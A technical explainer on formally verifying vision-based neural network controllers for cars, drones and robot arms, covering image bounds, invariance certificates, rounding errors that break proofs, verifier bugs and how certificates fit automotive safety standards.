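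Part of this gain comes from proving a weaker result. The proof uses only one image per state, so it cannot cover the same road in different light. It shows that the controller works in one set of conditions, and proving invariance would require a separate argument.

Geng and colleagues also measured the sources of the remaining looseness. On average, 67 to 78 per cent came from bounding the images and the controller's response to them, and the rest from the equations of motion. For the largest starting sets, the share from images and controller rose to 83 to 96 per cent. Better image bounds would therefore help more than better models of how the vehicle moves.

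Their verifier splits the starting states where the controller's actions differ most. After 800 seconds it had left 8 per cent of the pole's starting states undecided and 56 per cent of the braking car's, even though the car's test covered only two seconds of driving. These results are also about the image model. When Geng and colleagues compared that model with the original images, the braking car's path differed by an average of 4.45 per cent of the state range. An average does not limit the worst case, so it cannot extend the proof to the original system.

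### Assembling the image from moving parts

In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) cut a scene into parts and move each part with its own geometric formula instead of using a learned generator. For a two-link robot arm, the first link rotates by its joint angle. The second rotates by its own angle and also shifts with the end of the first.

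For each part, DeepG's method encloses every pixel between two linear functions of the movement. A mask αᵢ is 1 where part i covers a pixel and 0 where it doesn't. With a background Y₀ and two parts Y₁ and Y₂, where the second lies in front, the pixel is

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)Y₀ + α₁(1 − α₂)Y₁ + α₂Y₂.

The verifier bounds these products, passes the bounds through the controller and encloses the next set of states. Estornell and colleagues tested a pendulum, a pole on a cart and the two-link arm. For these three systems, bounding images of 100 by 100 pixels takes 4 to 26 seconds per time step. The controllers are fully connected networks with six layers.

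The computed sets remained useful for several steps and then became too loose, especially for the second link, whose position depends on both angles. Larger images also tended to give looser sets, but image size may not be the cause, because each size had its own controller and some controllers may behave less predictably than others.

The guarantee is sound for images assembled in this way. A simulator that redraws the arm at each angle may produce slightly different pixels, because rotating a picture blurs its edges. Estornell and colleagues say real scenes would need a further guarantee connecting them to the simulation. A road would also be harder to cut into parts than a robot arm, because its shape in the image changes with perspective.

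### A drone over a road made of triangles

*Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, studies a road-following drone and avoids loose image bounds by calculating the camera image exactly. It models the road and the trees beside it as coloured triangles. In its camera model, the image depends only on which pixel each corner of a triangle falls in, so the image stays the same as the camera moves until a corner crosses into another pixel. One run of the network covers all camera positions with the same image, just as one run of VeriVis covers all angles between two critical values.

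The drone's camera has 49 by 49 pixels. A corner 10 metres ahead shifts by one pixel when the drone moves 15 centimetres sideways, so a 1-centimetre movement changes that corner's pixel about one time in 15. But the larger scenes have hundreds of corners, so the camera can produce many different images from positions within a 1-centimetre cube. The drone's network has three convolutional and two fully connected layers, and it chooses between left, straight on and right. Each choice moves a region of positions to a new place, where it splits again, so the number of regions can grow exponentially.

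To limit this growth, a second version of the method groups regions that receive the same command and encloses them in one larger shape. If the larger shape hits an obstacle, the program traces the collision back to check whether it is real. Over a flight of 9.5 metres, this version proved 11 of 18 cases safe and found real collisions in the other 7. Each case took between half a minute and 45 minutes. The version without grouping ran out of time on 9 of the 11 safe cases.

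Each case starts from a cube 1 centimetre wide, or in one safe case a quarter of such a cube. Larger scenes typically take 18 minutes per cube, so a single row of cubes across 1 metre of road would take 30 hours. However, in all seven cases with collisions, a search that used the regions found at least one collision, while half an hour of random simulation from the same starting region found none.

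The proof is exact for the triangle scene, but the drone's motion is heavily simplified. The drone is a point without width, and its camera always faces straight ahead, so a command to turn left makes it slide diagonally. A car's camera turns with the car, and much of lane keeping is correcting the heading. Habeeb and colleagues describe how to add changes of direction but did not test this extension.

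They cite track tests by Fremont and colleagues as evidence that simulated results carry over to real vehicles. In those tests, 93.3 per cent of the behaviours that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track, and 62.5 per cent of those that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track. About one in 15 of the behaviours that were safe in simulation was therefore unsafe with a real car.

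## What can a certificate leave out or get wrong?

A network with a valid certificate can still be unfit to steer a car. A certificate can also be wrong about the software in the car, because the verifier analyses a model of the network and its camera rather than the real ones.

### A network that ignores the road

A network that always steers straight ahead satisfies every invariance property, even with a tolerance of zero. On a bend with a radius of 63 metres, the simulated Tesla of Ghalan and colleagues must turn its front wheels about 2.7 degrees, so this network's error would be more than three times the lane-width tolerance of 0.84 degrees.

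Engineers therefore have to test correctness separately. If the network's steering angle for the original frame is wrong by e and the network is t-safe for that frame, its error on every transformed version is at most e + t. For the straight-ahead network on this bend, t is 0 but e is 2.7 degrees.

A second useful test checks that the steering changes when it should, for example under yaw. The straight-ahead network fails this test because its steering never changes. To pass both a roll test and a yaw test, a network has to respond to the direction of the road.

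### Invariance to changes that matter

Less extreme networks can also ignore too much. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a network that is too sensitive to irrelevant changes from one that is too invariant to relevant ones. The paper demonstrates the second fault with a classifier whose layers are all invertible. The classifier outputs as many numbers as the image contains, but only 1,000 of them, the class scores, are used for classification.

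Jacobsen and colleagues combined the class scores from one ImageNet photograph with the network's unused outputs from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first. The network's error rate was 29.5 per cent, similar to that of ordinary classifiers. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which rewards a correct label but not the use of all the evidence for it. Because the pictures are artificial, the experiment does not show how often such cases occur in real photographs. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) looks for the same fault in common vision models by changing images in ways that keep the model's confidence the same.

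Excessive invariance can make a correct proof misleading. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined an MNIST classifier with a certified share of 87 per cent for pixel changes of up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tried to turn digits into different ones within this limit, altering 100 automatically and 50 by hand, and asked 40 people to label the results. They counted a digit as changed if at least 70 per cent of the people who saw it agreed on a new label. By this measure, 37 per cent of the automatic images and 88 per cent of the handmade ones had changed.

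The certified classifier gave 96 per cent of the automatic images their original labels, as expected from the proof. But its labels matched those given by people on only 63 per cent of these images and 12 per cent of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but the property it established relied on the false assumption that changes of up to 0.4 never turn one digit into another.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that training against pixel noise makes this fault worse. At a limit of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33 per cent of the digits whose label had changed, while a network trained to withstand such noise agreed on none. The comparison used only 21 digits, but an earlier paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019), reports the same tendency.

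In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue against the claim that this conflict is unavoidable. They measured the maximum-norm distance between images of different classes in four collections. After they set aside a few duplicates and noisy pictures, the smallest distance in each collection was 3 to 36 times the radius that robustness studies usually use. They also prove that if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust to changes of up to r.

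In MNIST, training digits of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, so the theorem allows a radius of up to about 0.37. The certified radius of 0.4 exceeds this limit. But Tramèr and colleagues also changed people's answers for 21 per cent of digits at a radius of 0.3, which is within the limit. The theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only digits that occur in the data and not the altered ones. It shows that a classifier can be accurate and robust on a collection of images, but not that every image in the certified ball should have the same label.

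*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that training against both kinds of error at once gives the best accuracy over a wide range of trade-offs between them, although the study used only one method of producing label-changing images. Tramèr and colleagues found that adding small rotations and shifts to training made noise-resistant networks agree with people more often, but still less often than an ordinary network.

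Rotation certificates avoid most of this problem, because a roll of 2 degrees cannot turn a left-hand bend into a right-hand one. The network may still have become invariant by ignoring something useful. For example, a network that uses only the nearest 10 metres of road, which fog hardly affects, would pass the fog test but react late to every bend. Testing it on clear frames with bends more than 10 metres ahead would reveal the fault.

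### From checked images to new ones

A local certificate covers versions of one recorded image, and a car rarely records exactly the same image again. The share of images certified is therefore an estimate of how the network would do on new images, and its margin of error assumes a random sample. Super-DeepG certified 65 of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, which gives a range of about 55 to 74 per cent. With 10,000 random images, the margin would be less than one percentage point either way.

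Cohen and colleagues instead used the first 100 test images, which made their results comparable with DeepG's. This is fair for comparing tools, but the first images may not represent the rest. According to the notes published with MNIST, the first 5,000 test digits are easier than the last 5,000, so the share certified among the first 100 is probably higher than it would be for the whole test set.

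Road video also provides less evidence than the same number of independent images would, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and all the frames may come from the same road, camera and season. Engineers should sample whole drives on different roads rather than single frames, and calculate the margin of error from the number of drives.

A car could also run the verifier on each new frame. FGV took about 0.11 seconds per driving image for rolls of up to 2 degrees. On similar hardware, this is too slow for 30 frames per second but fast enough for a network that updates the steering five times per second. The car would need a safe response for frames that fail the check, such as slowing down.

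### Separate certificates do not combine

Suppose a verifier proves that rotation and a change in brightness each move the steering by at most 0.06. Both results are within a tolerance of 0.1, but the two changes together could move the steering by 0.12.

Even 0.12 is not a guaranteed limit, because neither proof covers an image that is both rotated and brightened. Let θ be the angle in degrees, up to 2, and ν the change in brightness, up to 0.1. A network with a single ReLU could respond to them by moving the steering by

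0.2 · ReLU(θ/2 + 10ν − 1).

If only θ or only ν changes, θ/2 or 10ν is at most 1, so the steering stays the same. If both are at their maximum, the steering moves by 0.2, twice the tolerance. A network can therefore have a certified deviation of zero for each change alone and still fail when the two are combined.

To add the two limits safely, the verifier has to prove the brightness limit for every rotated version of the image, not just the original, which amounts to a proof over both ranges together. This matters in practice because Pei and colleagues found many failures when they combined image changes.

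### When rounding makes a proof false

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, in a format called floating point. Each addition rounds its result, so the order of the additions can change the total. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*. In 64-bit arithmetic, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 2020 is too small to affect the first sum. If the computer subtracts the two large numbers first, it gets the correct answer, 2020.

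*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that rounding can invalidate certificates for trained image classifiers. Jia and Rinard used MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in exact arithmetic, and tested five ways of computing a convolution in the PyTorch library. For each one, they found an image that MIPVerify certified as robust and a slightly changed version, within the certified range, that the network labelled differently.

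These failures occur on images where the smallest margin is so close to zero that a rounding error of one millionth is enough to change the label. Jia and Rinard prove that such images always exist for a continuous classifier that is robust on some image and does not give every image the same label. Different ways of computing a convolution round differently, so each has its own failures.

For an ordinary steering network, the simplest remedy is to leave some room. If a verifier proves that the steering moves by at most 0.09 and the tolerance is 0.1, rounding would have to add 0.01 to break the property. The verifier can also calculate an allowance. When a computer adds n products wⱼxⱼ in any order, using 32-bit numbers, the rounding error is at most about

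n · 6 × 10⁻⁸ · Σ |wⱼxⱼ|.

With 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 10, this gives 0.0006. The verifier widens each unit's limits by the amount calculated this way, then passes the wider limits to the next layer.

An allowance for rounding error is especially important if the network comes from someone the assessor does not trust. Zombori and colleagues built a small network in which two very large numbers cancel and the small remainder decides the label. The verifier MIPVerify lost the remainder to rounding and reported that no counterexample existed, although the network has one by design. It made the same mistake for all 8,500 settings they tried, with each of three solvers. Zombori and colleagues also showed how someone could use this flaw to hide a trigger in a working digit classifier that the verifier would not detect.

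In 64-bit arithmetic, the same kind of formula allows an error of about 12 for the smallest of these large numbers, while the remainder is only 1. A verifier with this allowance would return "unknown" instead of a false proof. Zombori and colleagues also suggest adding very small random changes to the weights, which defeats their construction. They expect other constructions are possible, so this is not a general solution.

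The formula assumes that the computer adds the products directly. Some fast convolution methods first combine the pixels in other ways and round more heavily, and Jia and Rinard say that nobody has shown how well such allowances work for these methods. They suggest using networks that compute with whole numbers, which avoid floating-point rounding. Szász and colleagues found a mismatch between verified and deployed networks, so the allowance must also cover every possible order of addition, or the engineer must fix the order used in the car.

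### Errors in the verifier's own code

Verifiers can also give wrong answers because of bugs. Jia and Rinard cite reports of occasional incorrect results from Reluplex, an early complete verifier, and from MIPVerify. Anyone can easily detect a false counterexample by running the network on the image, but a false proof can't be detected this way.

Engineers can test a verifier for false proofs by giving it networks with known counterexamples that a search is unlikely to find. Any proof it claims for such a network must be wrong. The counterexamples need to be hard to find because most tools would report an easy one before running their proof code, and mistakes in that code would go unnoticed. Zombori's network tests for rounding errors in this way. A verifier can pass such tests and still make mistakes on other networks.

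Other checks take less work. Engineers can compare the results for a range with those for a smaller range inside it, which would have exposed the contradictory subsampling results of Kouvaros and Lomuscio. They can also run two independently written verifiers, though both may share a mistake if they use the same library. The strongest option is a verifier that writes out each step of its proof for a short, separate program to check, because then only the short program has to be correct.

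### Differences between the modelled image and the camera's

The verifier's formula for an image change may not match what the camera and its software do. For example, the formula may rotate an existing image by interpolating its pixels, while a tilted camera records a new image of the scene. The camera may also adjust its exposure, compress the image and crop it before the network receives it.

A certificate could miss a real steering error if the verifier rotates a cropped image about the wrong point. For example, suppose a camera's image is 640 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees, and the steering network receives only a lower part of it, centred 100 pixels below the viewing axis. When the camera rolls by 2 degrees, the picture turns about the viewing axis, so the content at the centre of the crop moves about 3.5 pixels sideways. That shift looks like a yaw of about 0.6 degrees, for which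 Toromanoff's rule would change the steering wheel angle by 3.3 degrees. If the verifier instead rotates the crop about its own centre, the content there doesn't move, so the certificate doesn't cover this shift.

Even small differences in convention matter. Cohen and colleagues number the pixels from 1 to n but place the centre of rotation at n/2, which is half a pixel from the middle both horizontally and vertically. At 30 degrees, this shifts the picture by 0.37 pixels relative to a rotation about the exact middle. At a sharp black-and-white edge, that can change a pixel by more than a third of the full range. Their program may use a different convention from the printed formula, so an engineer would need to compare its images with those from the car's software.

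Durand and colleagues assume that the scene is flat, that the lens distortion is known and already corrected, and that no object blocks the view as the camera moves. Their results also depend on how the program fills the missing areas at the image border.

Ghalan and colleagues checked that the frames at the two ends of their weather blends match those the network saw while driving. Cropping and shrinking are linear, so blending two images after these steps gives the same result as blending them before, apart from rounding. Automatic exposure and compression are not linear, so the order would matter for them.

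If an engineer knows that the modelled image differs from the real one by at most ρ at each pixel, the verifier can widen its pixel limits by ρ. This is sound, but the resulting bounds can be too loose to be useful. Rounding to one of 256 grey levels alone changes a pixel by up to 0.002, and for the track-following network of Bukhari and colleagues, changes of 0.001 produced bounds that spanned most of the image. Larger differences, such as those from compression, could therefore make a proof impossible. Measuring ρ on test photographs gives only the largest difference seen so far, not a proven limit.

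Comparisons should include the network's steering as well as the pixels. Ghalan and colleagues abandoned the fog formula because of its effect on steering, even though it had accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation in the simulator's road pixels.

### What safety standards ask for

Safety standards concern the whole vehicle or its systems, while a certificate covers one mathematical property. Ghalan and colleagues name four standards that bear on steering networks:

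- **ISO 26262** covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by faults. It assigns safety requirements to components whose possible failures engineers can list.
- **ISO 21448** covers hazards that remain when nothing has broken.
- **ISO/PAS 8800** extends the safety argument to AI components in road vehicles.
- **UL 4600** covers the safety of an autonomous product as a whole.

ISO 21448 typically covers cases like a network that steers wrongly in fog, because every part may be working as designed. A camera that tilts because its bracket has come loose is closer to what ISO 26262 covers. Invariance certificates can provide evidence in both cases. Ghalan and colleagues see a difficulty common to all four standards: engineers cannot easily list the possible failures of the end-to-end networks that drive best.

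Developers usually present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. That use includes an operational design domain, the roads and conditions in which the system may drive. A certificate for a highway at 20 miles per hour would not support a claim about city streets or higher speeds.

Aviation has similar needs. Durand and colleagues, some of whom work for the aircraft maker Joby Aviation, say that regulated systems require formal guarantees for foreseeable operating conditions. Cohen and colleagues, from Airbus and the French research agency ONERA, want to verify networks that find runways during landing. Their method currently handles only classification, so they still have to extend it to networks that locate the runway in the image. Neither result amounts to approval by an aviation authority.

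### What a certificate adds to a safety case

The main argument for certificates is that testing cannot cover a continuous range of conditions. Road testing also takes a long time. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate that, for a road with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, showing an improvement would take about 6.62 billion test kilometres. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 100,000 kilometres a year, would need 66 years to drive that far. If the developer then changed the network, much of this evidence would no longer apply, whereas a verifier could check the new weights in minutes. An independent assessor with access to the weights could also repeat the check.

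The argument against relying on certificates is that the proof supports only one step of the safety case. Suppose a developer claims that fog will not make a car leave its lane, and supports this with a certificate like those of Ghalan and colleagues. The claim also needs a network that drives safely in clear weather and several assumptions that the verifier does not prove:

| Assumption | Evidence that could support it |
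|---|---|
| The blended images affect steering as real fog does | Comparisons of the network's steering at several fog densities |
| The checked positions represent the road | Checks at further positions, including some away from the lane centre |
| A small average deviation keeps the car in its lane | Drives at the fog strengths where the verifier finds the largest deviations |
| The verifier is correct | A second verifier and networks with known counterexamples |
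| The car runs the verified network | Recorded frames processed by both the car and the verifier's model |

If these five assumptions are independent and each has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 77 per cent. Testing the assumptions could raise this figure, but a tighter or faster proof would not. Ghalan and colleagues call verification a complement to simulation, and driving tests can check whether staying within the bounds keeps the car in its lane.

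Counterexamples need fewer assumptions than certificates. An engineer can confirm the failure by running the counterexample through the car's own software, even if the verifier contains mistakes. The engineer then has to decide whether the camera could record such an image and whether the steering error would last long enough to matter.
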